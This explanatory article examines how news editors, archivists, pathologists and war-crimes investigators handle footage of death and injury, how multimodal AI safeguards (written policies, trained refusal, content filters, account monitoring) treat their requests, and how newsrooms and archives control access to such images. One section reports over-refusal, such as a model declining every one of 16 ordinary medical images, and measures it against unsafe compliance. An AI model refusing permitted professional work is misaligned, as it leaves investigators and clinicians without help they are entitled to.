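# Disturbing footage, its professional users, and the safety rules of multimodal AI

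## What do professionals want AI to do with disturbing footage?

Disturbing footage means real photographs, video or audio of death, injury, torture or similar suffering. Some people handle it for work. News editors decide whether to run a photograph from a bombing, archivists catalogue film of wars and massacres, forensic pathologists photograph the dead to work out how they died, and human rights investigators search phone videos for evidence of crimes. Much of this work is slow, and it can cause secondary trauma, the psychological harm from repeated exposure to records of other people's suffering.

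Many of these professionals now want help from multimodal models, AI models that take in or produce images, audio or video as well as text. An early trial in digital forensics, *Scout* (2025), tested whether several such models could pick out the files relevant to a case from images and short videos. Current models can tell that a video is violent. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) gave 799 test clips to a single audio-visual model, which flagged the violent ones with an F1 score of 0.968 (the score penalises both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Professionals also want to know what happened in the clip, where, and to whom. But developers fit the same models with safeguards, measures that limit what a model does, partly to keep violent images under control.

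### One clip and four requests

An invented example makes the requests easier to compare. A bystander uses a phone to film a strike on a market. The three-minute video shows two bodies, a wounded child, the faces of several bystanders, and legible shop signs.

Before anyone in the newsroom watches a clip in full, a news editor on deadline would want an AI to report exactly when bodies or a child appear, what people are shouting, and in which language. The editor would also want it to check for signs of tampering, and then perhaps to make a copy with the faces and wounds blurred.

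An archivist has less time pressure and many more files. Eron, Edwards and Issacharoff (2026), in *Symposium on Visual Investigations*, describe the Bangladesh Protest Archive, which holds more than 10,000 images and videos of state violence during the July 2024 uprising. Such an archive receives the same video several times from different platforms, sometimes cut short or degraded. For the market clip, the archivist would ask a model to find the other copies, transcribe and translate the speech, and write a neutral description so that a researcher could find the clip by searching for a striped awning or a shop's name.

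A forensic pathologist needs to see the wounds, so blurring would defeat the purpose. The pathologist would ask for still frames of each visible injury, a description of its position and shape, and a first sorting into burns, blunt injuries and wounds from fragments. There is demand for this kind of help. *DRDarkNet*, a study of software that classifies autopsy photographs, notes that examining injuries one at a time delays diagnosis when a body has many of them. General chatbots were poor at classifying injuries not long ago. In *From Description to Diagnostics*, ChatGPT-4, a model now several generations old, was 68% accurate on photographs of gunshot entrance wounds, even after the researchers had coached it with examples. It did better at recognising intact skin, at 95%. A shaky phone video would be harder to assess than these photographs.

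A war-crimes investigator would first ask the AI to read the shop signs, because they may give the location. The investigator would then ask it to list every weapon, uniform and explosion with its timestamp, line the clip up with other videos of the same strike, and check whether any face or voice recurs elsewhere in the collection. The investigator would still make the legal judgment about whether the strike was a crime. As Eron and colleagues say of arrests, a model may identify that someone appears to be in handcuffs, but it cannot reliably determine whether the arrest was unlawful.

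### How visual investigators use AI in 2026

The investigator's list is close to existing practice. Visual investigators reconstruct events from videos, photographs and satellite images, much of them public, and work in newsrooms, human rights organisations and small specialist groups. In the Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne, who co-founded the newspaper's visual investigations team, describes an example from early in the war in Gaza. His team wanted to know how many of the largest bombs had fallen in areas that Israel had designated as safe for civilians. Because such bombs leave distinctive craters in sandy ground, the team used an AI model to compare satellite images from before and after. It identified more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. A reporter then checked every one to rule out old craters and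 misidentified water towers.

In Browne's other uses, too, software narrows the search and a person confirms the result. The team worked with a computer vision company to trace a Chinese surveillance balloon through satellite images from shortly after its launch until it reached North America. An algorithm can also go through a week of security-camera footage and mark the moments when something moves or a given object appears. Browne finds the tools weaker on complex shapes with inconsistent features, which limits their use on scenes such as a street full of rubble and people. According to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026), the digital investigations team at Human Rights Watch also used AI to analyse the text of nearly 40,000 posts for a report on civilian killings in Burkina Faso.

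The Bangladesh project gives the most detailed account of a multimodal model analysing violent video. Its researchers used VSIN, a platform that removes duplicates, transcribes speech in several languages, and stores a generated description of each 30-second segment so that people can search the footage in ordinary words. Google's Gemini wrote descriptions and estimated locations, while open-source models matched faces and voices and drew boxes around weapons. One of the three authors created VSIN and the other two work for organisations involved in the project, so their evaluation is not independent, though it does report the system's mistakes.

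Some of those mistakes are directly relevant to the market clip. Gemini placed one video at a college because of a sign that marked the start of the road to the college. It placed another image in Fulbaria because a police box carried the name of the Fulbaria Traffic Zone, which extends beyond Fulbaria. In both cases the model had read the sign correctly, and it took someone with local knowledge to see the error.

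Eron and colleagues also warn that a researcher's instructions can change the description. The model may call a person a protester if asked for a human rights researcher's view, but call the same person a rioter if asked for an analyst's view of threats to public order. A generated description can also influence what a researcher then notices in the video. Asking the model how certain it is does not help much, because its answer is not a reliable guide to its accuracy. They responded to these problems by asking only about observable details (police, smoke, gunshots, signs) and having a person verify every finding.

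Investigators also worry about whether footage can be trusted. *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, a September 2026 feature in Columbia Journalism Review, collects the views of leading practitioners. Imogen Piper of The Washington Post is less concerned about exposing fakes than about convincing a distrustful public that a real video is real. Henk van Ess, who trains investigators and builds tools for them, fears what he calls hybrid images, such as a genuine photograph of an atrocity in which someone has changed only the badge on a soldier's uniform. He thinks detection software alone will fail to catch these images, and that traditional detective work alone probably will too. In an interview with Poynter (2026), he put the human share of visual forensics at 60 to 70%. Browne, citing the media-forensics expert Hany Farid, calls the contest between generating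 and detecting fakes an arms race.

Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle. CNTI (2026), a research centre for news and technology, lists source protection among the reasons investigative journalists adopt AI unevenly, along with cost, expertise and data quality. Uploading the market clip to a company's servers would also share the bystanders' faces with that company. Brad Samuels, founding partner of the investigations practice SITU Research, told Columbia Journalism Review that his group is considering what security rules should apply to a tool that uses Gemini, compared with a language model that runs offline.

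### Analysis and generation

The four professionals above asked only for analysis, which means work on footage the user supplies, such as describing, transcribing, translating, tagging or blurring it. Professionals sometimes also want generation, which means making new images, audio or video. An editor might prefer a drawing of the market to a photograph of the bodies, and Human Rights Watch builds 3D models of attack sites. But people also use generation to make fakes. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* describes how, for a decade, people passed off the same three video game clips as the opening of each new war. Now anyone can make a new clip to order and easily remove the watermark that should identify it.

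Developers' rules distinguish between generating disturbing material and working with material a user supplies. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, bars them from generating extreme gore except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or similar contexts. This is a context exception, a rule that allows otherwise barred material for a stated purpose. The Model Spec is more permissive about material the user supplies. The model should comply with limited requests to transform or analyse it, even if the output would otherwise be off limits, as long as the model adds no new disallowed content and does not fill in missing parts. OpenAI reasons that a translation or summary gives someone who already has the content little extra power to do harm, and that moderators and annotators need such help.

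That reasoning easily covers a transcript of the market clip, but it is less persuasive for some of the investigator's other requests. A model could use the shop signs to work out a street address the user didn't have, and matching a stranger's face to a second video reveals far more than the face alone. An investigator needs both the address and the match to establish what happened, but someone who wanted to find and silence the witnesses would need them too. Analysis is generally the safer activity, but its risk depends on how much the model adds to what the user already had.

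The border is also unclear in places. If software sharpens an unreadable sign by inventing plausible letters, it has generated part of the picture, and an investigator who relies on those letters has contaminated the evidence. Van Ess's altered badge is the same kind of edit, done maliciously.

### Four layers that can stop a request

A user who gets no answer about the market clip often cannot tell why, because developers limit their systems at several points.

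The written policy, which comes first, consists of usage rules for people and, at some companies, a separate statement of how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) stresses that this statement describes the model, not the whole product, and that the model does not always follow it.

The next layer is trained refusal, in which developers train the model to decline certain requests and answer others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the model should refuse to provide instructions or planning that could help someone commit violence, but should still discuss violence when people ask neutral questions for factual, historical or educational reasons.

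Content filters are classifiers outside the model that score inputs or outputs and block those above a set severity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three checks in one product. A language model checks the request before it reaches the image generator, a second model then checks all the text and images going in, and the second model also checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that a classifier can also trigger extra instructions that steer the model's response instead of blocking it.

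The last layer, account monitoring, checks for patterns across many conversations. OpenAI's automated systems flag accounts, and trained staff review them in context. The company bans users who have seriously broken the rules, and those users can appeal.

These layers can conflict, which causes problems for professionals. The policy may allow the pathologist's question and the model may be able to answer it, while a filter that scores only the image blocks the upload. An archivist who submits hundreds of such clips in a week might look like someone with an unhealthy interest in them. OpenAI acknowledges that the model rarely has full information about a user's situation or intent. An account can hold that information, so verified-use tiers usually work through accounts. These tiers are levels of access with adjusted safeguards for people whose identity and purpose someone has checked. An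 open model that runs offline avoids the company's filters and monitoring, so the only safeguards left, for the investigator and everyone else, are any refusals it learned in training.

### Two kinds of error

Safeguards can fail in two ways. Over-refusal is declining a request that the developer's policy allows, such as translating what the bystanders are shouting. Unsafe compliance is fulfilling a request that the policy forbids, such as making a realistic fake of the same market with more bodies and another army's insignia.

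Researchers have to measure the two separately, because each has its own denominator:

- over-refusal rate = allowed requests that the system declined ÷ all allowed requests
- unsafe compliance rate = forbidden requests that the system fulfilled ÷ all forbidden requests

How often an AI system complies with unsafe requests is a poor guide to how often it refuses acceptable ones, and vice versa. A system that declines everything never complies unsafely but is useless, while one that answers everything never over-refuses. Both errors occur in practice. In *An Exploratory Study*, Gemini declined to interpret any of 16 ordinary urology images in 2025, while in OpenAI's own tests, its 2026 image generators still let through a small share of forbidden violent pictures.

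Studies can miscount refusals. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measures over-refusal on harmless questions by searching each response for phrases from a fixed list. The list includes "self-care", so a model that described the market clip in full and then suggested self-care to the viewer could be counted as refusing.

Over-refusal and unsafe compliance harm different people. When a model over-refuses, investigators go back to watching the footage themselves or give up on part of the archive. When it complies unsafely, it may harm bystanders, the families of the dead, or a public that mistakes a fake for evidence. Moving a filter's threshold generally reduces one error by increasing the other. Better information about the request or the person making it might reduce both. The case for treating professionals differently depends on whether AI developers can use that information to serve editors,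 archivists, pathologists and investigators without giving other people more means to do harm.

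## How do newsrooms decide what their audiences see?

Journalists who cover a bombing have to look at the footage to find out what happened. Editorial codes mostly deal with the later decision of how much of that footage to show an audience that did not ask to see it. An editor can use the market clip to confirm that the strike took place, identify the street and count the dead, and still publish none of the frames that show the bodies.

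Several kinds of organisation write these codes. Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) are news agencies, which sell text, photographs and video to other outlets, so their rules cover both what they send to clients and what they show the public themselves. The BBC has guidelines for its own output, and Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, sets binding rules for broadcasters. In the US, the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) and the Radio Television Digital News Association (RTDNA) publish codes of ethics for their professions. All of them allow disturbing images when the journalistic reason is good enough. They differ more on what an editor may do to the picture, and on how much weight to give the people in it compared with the people watching.

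### From the raw clip to the audience

Editors first check that the footage is genuine. Reuters' *Standards & Values* requires journalists to state clearly where outside material came from, and the label "handout" is not enough. For the market clip, an editor would want the original file and accounts from the person who filmed it and other witnesses.

Newsrooms then decide whether there is a reason to show the footage. Reuters asks its journalists to have a valid news reason and to consider whether the material is necessary to understand the event. Besides the distress graphic images cause, Reuters is concerned that they can damage the dignity of the people in them and overwhelm viewers so much that they no longer take in the facts. But it also tells its journalists not to sanitise violence. In the Associated Press's *Vetting and coping with violent imagery*, Fergus Bell, who worked on footage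 from members of the public, said the agency never used more than it needed to illustrate the story. He also asked whether publishing would give a platform to the people who made the video, a serious worry when armed groups film the killings they carry out.

How much of the market clip to show depends on the story. If nobody disputes that the strike killed two people, a wide shot of the wrecked stalls gives the audience most of what it needs. If the army responsible denies that anyone died, the case for showing the bodies is much stronger because they are the evidence of the deaths.

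Editors then consider the dead and their families. RTDNA's code asks journalists to treat the people they cover with respect and dignity, and RTDNA's *Graphic Content* points out that the code does not distinguish between the living and the dead. The NPPA asks photographers to intrude on private grief only when the public has an overriding need to see it. The BBC's Editorial Guidelines (2019) warn against gratuitous close-ups of faces and serious injuries, and allow programmes to show someone being killed in very few circumstances.

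These rules would lead an editor to avoid showing the faces in the market clip, though hiding a face may not be enough to prevent recognition. In Media Helping Media's training exercise *Privacy protection*, a duty editor has taken a frame from a similar video that shows a dead man in distinctive clothing. His family could recognise the clothes and learn of his death from a news site. The wounded child is a separate problem, because AP generally does not identify children who witness crimes unless a manager approves.

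### Cropping, blurring and choosing another frame

The news editor in the market example wanted a copy of the clip with faces and wounds blurred, but a still from that copy would be hard to publish under the Associated Press's rules. The agency's *Telling the Story* permits cropping and small corrections to tone and colour but forbids other digital changes to a photograph, even blurring the background. If an obscene image is essential to the story, a department manager may approve blurring the offensive part. Whether an open wound counts as obscene is a matter of judgment. Reuters also forbids altering images beyond the normal preparation for editorial use.

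The agencies are protecting the picture as a record, because once an editor removes something from it, readers have to trust that nothing else is missing. That leaves editors mainly with cropping the picture or choosing another one. AP tells its staff to link stories to the least offensive image that serves the purpose. DW, the German broadcaster, gives journalists the example of showing a child's bloodstained clothes instead of the dead child. A crop can also mislead, for example by cutting out a soldier standing next to the body, but everything left in the frame is real. An AI tool that painted clean skin over a wound would break both agencies' rules, even if the intention was kind.

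### Who decides, and for which audience

Reuters usually requires a senior editor to decide on graphic material. At AP, a department manager approves blurring, and a senior manager must vet any material that shows hostages or conveys their kidnappers' demands. Referral brings in someone who has not spent the day on the story and can compare the picture with others the organisation has run or rejected. Referral is also slow, which is one reason live coverage is difficult. The BBC's guidelines require a delay on live pictures of events such as sieges, so that someone has a few seconds to cut away.

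What a newsroom shows can also depend on the audience. Reuters may send its broadcast clients footage that it would not put on its own consumer website. AP writes warnings into the notes that accompany its pictures, and sometimes also limits how it distributes them. In 2016 it distributed a photograph of a naked man in Times Square but kept it out of the automatic feeds of large portals such as Yahoo. Editors there could still use the picture if they downloaded it themselves.

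Ofcom's rules focus on the audience. Under its *Section two* (2021), a broadcaster must be able to justify potentially offensive material, including violence, distress and violations of human dignity, by its context. Context includes the programme's content and purpose, the channel, the time of day, the programmes on either side, the audience's probable size and expectations, how far the broadcaster can tell viewers what is coming, and the effect on anyone who comes across the material unawares. The same market clip might therefore be acceptable in a late documentary about the war but not in a short bulletin between children's programmes.

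Parts of that definition make little sense online, where there is no schedule. In July 2026 Ofcom proposed separate rules for the BBC's online material. The new rules would drop the watershed, the evening hour before which broadcasters must not show material unsuitable for children, and adapt the meaning of context for online use. For the BBC's on-demand programmes, the existing code already replaces the time of broadcast with the nature of access, such as whether anything stops a child from opening the video.

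### AP and the photograph from the border

In June 2019 a photographer for the Mexican newspaper La Jornada took a picture of a father and his small daughter who had drowned while trying to reach the United States. According to Poynter, journalists at the Associated Press (AP) interviewed police officers and other witnesses and examined the original file for signs of improper editing. Editors in New York and Mexico City then discussed the picture at length. AP's *Spotlight on migrant perils at the border* records that the managing editor, the vice president for standards and the heads of photography took part and agreed that AP should surround the picture with reporting on who the two were and how they died.

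The Associated Press' *Why we published a border deaths photo* explains that the agency does not distribute highly disturbing photographs for their own sake, but that some can convey the human cost of events in a way that words cannot. AP's reasons also concerned the subject of the photo, since hundreds of people die each year trying to cross that border and photographs rarely show it.

AP then decided where to post the picture on social media. Associated Press' *Coverage of migrant drownings photo* explains that AP kept it off its Facebook page but posted it on Twitter, even though Facebook offered a way to cover a sensitive photograph and Twitter did not. AP reasoned that people go to Twitter expecting open argument, and it gave that expectation more weight than the ability to cover the image.

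Other editors made different decisions about the same photograph. USA Today's senior team agreed unanimously to publish but limited its use of the pictures, added warnings for readers and sent an advisory to its local newsrooms. iMediaEthics' *NYT, AP, USA Today on Why they published Dead Migrants Photo* also reports questions for editors, including how publication would affect relatives and whether the decision would be the same if the victims were different people or had died somewhere else. The last question is uncomfortable for newsrooms that show the bodies of foreigners more readily than those of local people.

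AP traced the drowned man's mother on the day the picture came out. This gave her a voice in the coverage, but it was too late for her to have much say in whether AP published it.

### The Washington Post and *Terror on Repeat*

The Washington Post involved families earlier in *Terror on Repeat* (2023), its account of American mass shootings with AR-15 rifles. The newspaper published police photographs from several scenes for the first time, including some from inside the school in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers.

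Such pictures are usually absent partly because of editorial restraint, but also because police normally close off the scene before photographers arrive. The Journalist's Resource quotes John Temple, a former editor of the Rocky Mountain News, as saying that "editors can't publish photos they don't have". The Post did have them, so it had to decide whether to publish them.

The newspaper argued for publishing the images because Americans debate this weapon without knowing what it does to a room full of people. It consulted relatives of victims, warned readers about what they would see, and left out images in which a dead person was recognisable, because it judged the harm to families greater than the journalistic value. Readers saw bloodstained floors, bullet damage and body bags.

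This compromise protected identities and kept much of the information, but it still left out most of what a rifle bullet does to a body, which was close to the centre of the Post's case for publishing. A newspaper can also give families notice and listen to them, but it cannot do what they all want when they disagree. One parent may want the public to see what happened to their child, while another whose child died in the same room may find any picture of it unbearable.

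### Charlie Kirk and the end of the gatekeeper

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, as he spoke to a crowd at Utah Valley University. Many in the crowd were filming, and close-up videos of the shot hitting his neck spread across social media almost at once.

Anyone could find the video of Kirk's killing in seconds, so editors were deciding only whether to show it themselves. Many broadcasters stopped the video before the shot and resumed it as the crowd ran. A few outlets included the sound of the shot or a blurred picture of the impact. The news reason for showing the wound was weak, since nobody doubted that Kirk was dead or how he had died. Withholding the video protected only people who had not gone looking for it, but that group may still have been large, because many people keep a news channel or website open without expecting to see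 someone killed.

When a video is widely available, it is harder to argue that editors who withhold it are keeping information from the public. The argument from dignity still applies, because Kirk's family had at least as much reason to object to the hundredth copy as to the first.

### Does restraint hide the violence?

Critics argue that these rules make violence look cleaner than it is. If every editor picks the wide shot, the public sees only smoke and rubble and forms its opinion of the war from those images. *Dealing with graphic content is a moral minefield for journalists* presents both this argument and the opposing one, that some pictures are too gruesome for the public and give fanatics something to copy. It cites the coverage of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, when most newspapers put close-ups of the beaten Libyan leader on their front pages.

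David Jackson's photograph of Emmett Till, the Black teenager whom white men murdered in Mississippi in 1955, is a good historical example for the critics. It showed what the killers had done to his face and helped to galvanise the public. But Till's mother had chosen an open casket because she wanted people to see. When a family makes that choice, the arguments from truth and from dignity both support publication. With the market clip, nobody yet knows what the families want.

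AP tells its critics that it does show some of the dead, but not all. During the war in Gaza, its editor-at-large for standards told Poynter (2023) that every war leaves mangled bodies and that AP withholds many such pictures out of respect for the audience, the victims and their families. Editors discuss each picture and ask whether its news value justifies showing it.

This answer is reasonable for a single picture, but less so for a year's coverage. Even if each decision to use the milder frame is defensible, together they can give a misleading impression of a war, and under a case-by-case rule nobody is responsible for noticing. Such a rule can also hide favouritism, which is why DW advises journalists to hold foreign and domestic images to the same standard. Keeping the full footage available to investigators, courts and historians partly answers the objection, but the audience still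 has to rely on the editor's selection.

### What warnings do

Newsroom codes rely heavily on warnings. Reuters puts a screen reading "Warning: Graphic Content" before its packaged videos, and other outlets do something similar. Psychologists have tested the two common explanations of how warnings help: people who would be upset can avoid the material, and those who continue can brace themselves.

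Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet (2023) combined the results of 12 studies of trigger warnings in a meta-analysis. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* summarises it, and Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* gives the effect sizes from the 2022 preprint as values of d, the difference between warned and unwarned people, measured in standard deviations.

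| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 |
| Emotional reaction afterwards | 9 | 0.02 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 |

A d of 0.43 means that the average person who was warned was more anxious than about two-thirds of those who weren't. The other three effects are close to zero. So warnings made people more anxious beforehand but had little effect on whether they looked or how upset they were when they did.

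There are limits on how far this applies to news. According to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*, the researchers included only warnings that the material might stir up memories or emotions connected with past experiences. They left out general warnings such as film age ratings, which a plain "graphic content" label may resemble more closely. Most of the studies tested adults in Western countries in a single session and measured their reactions immediately.

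Research on Instagram's sensitive-content screens, which blur an image until the user taps to uncover it, is closer to what news audiences encounter online. Flinders University's *Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (2023) describes work in which Bridgland and colleagues first asked people what they would do if they saw one. About 80% said they would uncover the image, and when people later used a mock feed, about 85% uncovered the first screened image they came across. Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi then tested, in *To look or not to look* (2024), whether curiosity wore off over a series of screens. They found that the screens did not deter vulnerable people either.

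*A nervous wait* (2023) went on to measure how people felt, in three experiments with American adults:

- **A mock feed with a choice.** In five minutes of browsing, 263 people uncovered an average of 71% of the negative images, and just over half uncovered every one. Anxiety rose whether or not they had uncovered them all.
- **Screens with nothing behind them.** Among 203 people, those who saw 20 blurred screens with warnings became more anxious (d = 0.39), although they never saw the pictures. Those who saw plain grey squares did not (d = 0.02).
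- **Images with and without screens.** All 220 people saw the same negative images, half of them with a warning screen before each. Anxiety rose by similar amounts in both groups, and the data were about six times more likely if the screens made no difference than if they made things worse.

The third experiment is the best test of whether people brace themselves, because nobody could skip a picture, and it found no sign that they do. The first is less decisive about avoidance because the researchers had told participants to expect questions about the images, which gave them a reason to look. The researchers excluded 34 people who said they had uncovered screens because they thought the task required it, but others could have felt a milder obligation to look.

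The same results also show a use for the screens. On average, people left 29% of the negative images covered, and about 5% of participants never uncovered any. Blurring lets readers decide whether to look, even if most choose to. A written warning above an uncovered photograph cannot give them that choice, because they have often seen the photograph before they finish the sentence. The choice may matter a great deal to a user who has just lost someone in a similar attack, but this would barely show in an average across a few hundred volunteers. The Mental Elf gives another example, from Australia, where seeing images of people who have died can violate strongly held prohibitions among some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. A warning there lets someone follow their community's rule, regardless of its effect on their anxiety.

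People seem to value the choice. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, interviewees said that blurring self-harm images let them choose whether to look, provided the warning named the kind of content. But people are poor judges of what they will do. In *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of the students surveyed expected a warning to make them avoid the material, and 71% expected it to make others do so, far more avoidance than the experiments found.

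Simister (2024), in *Beyond the blur*, found that people uncovered sensitive content screens least often when the screens described what was underneath. Much of the urge to look comes from not knowing what is there, and a label that says only "sensitive content" adds to it. *Adding brief content related information to sensitive content screens* found that a brief description did not raise anxiety any further, but a detailed one did. Simister also found that coping instructions, such as telling people to distract themselves or think about the picture differently, reduced distress afterwards.

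For the market clip, a blurred frame with the words "shows dead bodies" would probably serve viewers better than "Warning: Graphic Content" or a sentence describing the injuries. Neither the blur nor the label would help the families of the two people who died, so an editor still has to decide whether to show the bodies before deciding how to label them.

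## How do archives and pathologists control access to images of the dead?

Archives and pathologists often decide request by request, after asking who wants to see an image and why, whereas an editor makes one decision for everyone who will see it. An archive might refuse to show the market clip to a curious visitor but let a doctor who studies blast injuries watch it. This works only if someone can check the answers and judges them fairly.

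### Conditions in a national archive

The US National Archives lets anyone read most of its paper records on the 1963 assassination of President John F. Kennedy, but it is stricter about physical evidence such as the rifle. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions about JFK Assassination Records*, researchers must name the exact exhibit they want, list the photographs, drawings and descriptions of it they have already studied, and explain why these were not enough. The rule protects fragile objects, but it would also suit disturbing images, because someone who only needs to know where a wound was can often work from a diagram.

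The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of 2008, describe supervised appointments for viewing some original documents, with a staff member handling the records and staying throughout. Supervised viewing makes it hard to copy a picture and pass it on, but it also excludes people who cannot travel. Until recently, researchers generally had to go to Maryland to see the archive's copies of the Zapruder film, the home movie that shows President Kennedy being shot. After an agreement with the copyright holder, anyone can now download it. Kennedy's autopsy photographs remain closed to the public, so access to the two records depends on who controls the rights as well as on how distressing they are.

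Archives also close records for fixed periods, often until the people the records could hurt are likely to have died. Caroline Kennedy donated the suit her mother wore the day President Kennedy was assassinated under a deed that closes it for 100 years from 2003. Under the National Archives' 2005 regulations, donors' terms could keep material closed for long periods, but staff could sometimes provide a copy with the restricted parts removed. Readers who were refused access could appeal to the Deputy Archivist.

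Many archives also require readers to sign a promise, for example not to name private individuals or publish pictures of them. This gives the archive clear grounds to bar anyone who breaks the promise, though it does not prevent misuse.

Once a record is online, an archive can take down its own copy but not the copies others have made. The UK's National Archives accepts requests to remove a record from its website or to close one that used to be open. Archives can also act without a request. The Mary Ferrell Foundation, a private US archive, left 16 pages of autopsy photographs out of its online copy of the files on Senator Robert F. Kennedy's assassination. It explained in *2025 RFK Records Releases* (2025) that people of all ages use the internet and that medical professionals could find the pictures elsewhere.

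### The Kennedy autopsy photographs

Navy staff photographed and X-rayed President Kennedy's body during the autopsy, and the Secret Service kept the images in a safe for the next 17 months. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Katz v. National Archives and Records Administration* (1995), Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, had them sent in a locked footlocker to the president's former secretary in April 1965. She had an office in the National Archives building but did not work for the government. The archivists had no key and did not know what the footlocker contained.

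Congress then passed a law that let the government acquire evidence about the assassination. After what a congressional committee later called heated negotiations, the family agreed in October 1966 to donate the images under a deed of gift, a contract in which the donor sets conditions. The deed admits two groups:

- **Official investigators**, meaning people acting for a federal body with authority to investigate the assassination.
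- **Recognised experts** in pathology or related areas of science and technology, if they have a serious purpose relevant to the investigation.

A representative of the family decides whether an expert has the right qualifications and purpose. Burke Marshall, a former Justice Department official, was the first representative, and Paul Kirk held the role by 2008. The restrictions last until the president's widow, children, parents, brothers and sisters have all died. In November 1966, The New York Times reported that no private person would see the images for at least five years.

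John Nichols, a Kansas physician, asked for access during that period. In *Nichols v. United States* (1971), the judge in the federal district court in Kansas presumed that he was a qualified pathologist with experience of gunshot wounds, but ruled against him because the five years had not passed and he did not have the family representative's permission. The judge also complained that officials could use the many exemptions in the public records law to obstruct a highly qualified researcher with the best intentions.

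John Lattimer, a urologist and Columbia University professor who also studied ballistics, was apparently the first expert from outside government to see the images. The family chose him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dr. John K. Lattimer, 92; urologist, ballistics expert on JFK evidence*. He came away convinced that the official account was right. The deed's phrase "related areas" is broad enough to cover him, but admitting a urologist before any independent forensic pathologist invited suspicion that the family was choosing sympathetic experts.

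Cyril Wecht, a forensic pathologist and prominent critic of the official account, gained access later in 1972. In his memoir, quoted at length in *The Wecht Conclusion that Dare Not Speak Its Name, Part Two* (Litwin, 2024), Wecht says Marshall did not answer his letters until a New York Times reporter intervened. Marshall then insisted on meeting him in person in Connecticut. Wecht got permission nine months after he first applied. Most pathologists could not have got a national newspaper's help, and nothing in his account suggests that the delay helped anyone check his credentials.

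Wecht compared two inventories and found that the later one omitted some of the photographs and tissue slides, and the container that had held the president's brain. He told the reporter, and the newspaper ran the story on its front page. By Wecht's account, government experts who had examined the material in 1968 knew about the gap but had not mentioned it. An independent expert's access therefore made the gap public. But Litwin, a critic of conspiracy theories about the assassination, points out that Wecht's memoir leaves out his own conclusion from the visit, that the fatal shot came from behind, as the government had said. A gatekeeper can check an expert's qualifications but has little control over which findings the expert later publicises.

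The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court upholds family control over JFK autopsy photos* describes Mark Katz, who did not qualify for access, as a photohistorian who wanted the pictures for a book about the assassination. He argued that they had always been government records, because the navy had made them and the Secret Service had received them, and so were never the family's to give away. The D.C. Circuit held instead that they had been the president's personal papers from the start, partly because everyone who handled them had treated them that way. Congress had also left them out of its 1992 law opening the assassination records, after a Senate committee examined the deed and concluded that it balanced professionals' need for access with the family's privacy.

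One reasonable objection is that relatives should not choose who examines evidence about the killing of a head of state. The public has to trust the few people they admit, and those people have disagreed. In the 1990s the Assassination Records Review Board, a temporary federal agency, showed the archive's photographs to a woman who had developed post-mortem pictures of President Kennedy in 1963. She testified under oath that the pictures she developed were different from those in the archive. Outside historians cannot compare the originals themselves.

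Despite the deed, several books have printed autopsy photographs of the president, and the National Archives says that none of them came from its collection. The deed governs the archive's copies but not any that left official hands before 1966 or by another route.

### What families can stop

Most families have no deed of gift and must rely on the law. The leading US case is *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), about photographs of Vince Foster, a White House lawyer who died of a gunshot wound in 1993. Several official investigations found that he had killed himself. Allan Favish, a California attorney who doubted this, requested the photographs under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records.

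The Supreme Court refused. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Foster's family had its own privacy interest in avoiding the suffering that publication could cause, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. To overcome that interest, someone who alleges official misconduct must go beyond suspicion and produce evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe it might have happened.

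The Reporters Committee and other news organisations had supported Favish, arguing that there was a clear public interest in the unnatural death of an official who held information relevant to an investigation of senior figures. The evidence rule can be circular, since the photographs a requester cannot see may be the only evidence of a cover-up. The rule was easier to defend in Foster's case because several inquiries had already examined his death. In an earlier lawsuit over the Foster photographs, the judges declined to look at them even in private before ruling. They were certain the pictures would be disturbing and saw no sign that the agency had acted in bad faith (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1999).

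Favish could not ask to be treated as an expert. Justice Kennedy noted that the Act provides no way to let one requester check a theory while forbidding wider circulation, so disclosure to one person is disclosure to everyone. A court therefore has to weigh the family's distress at full publication even when the requester only wants to look at the images. The Kennedy family's deed avoids this problem because it allows access to be limited to a single pathologist.

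After the racing driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash at Daytona, Florida, in February 2001, news organisations sought his autopsy photographs under the state's unusually open records laws. Within weeks the legislature made photographs, video and audio recordings of autopsies confidential. The surviving spouse may see and copy them. If there is no spouse, the right passes to the parents, and then to the adult children. Anyone else needs a court to find good cause. The judge considers whether the images are necessary to evaluate the government's conduct, how seriously disclosure would intrude on the family, whether there is a less intrusive way, and whether similar information is available in other public records. Anyone who gets the court's permission must view the images under the supervision of the official who keeps them.

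Before the law passed, the Orlando Sentinel and Earnhardt's widow had already reached a settlement that let an independent expert in injuries examine the photographs and report his findings, without giving the newspaper copies. The newspaper was investigating safety in motor racing and wanted to know what kind of head injury had killed Earnhardt. The settlement was less intrusive than publishing the pictures and still gave the public an answer about the cause of death. It worked because the newspaper had a specific question for the expert, rather than a general request to inspect the evidence.

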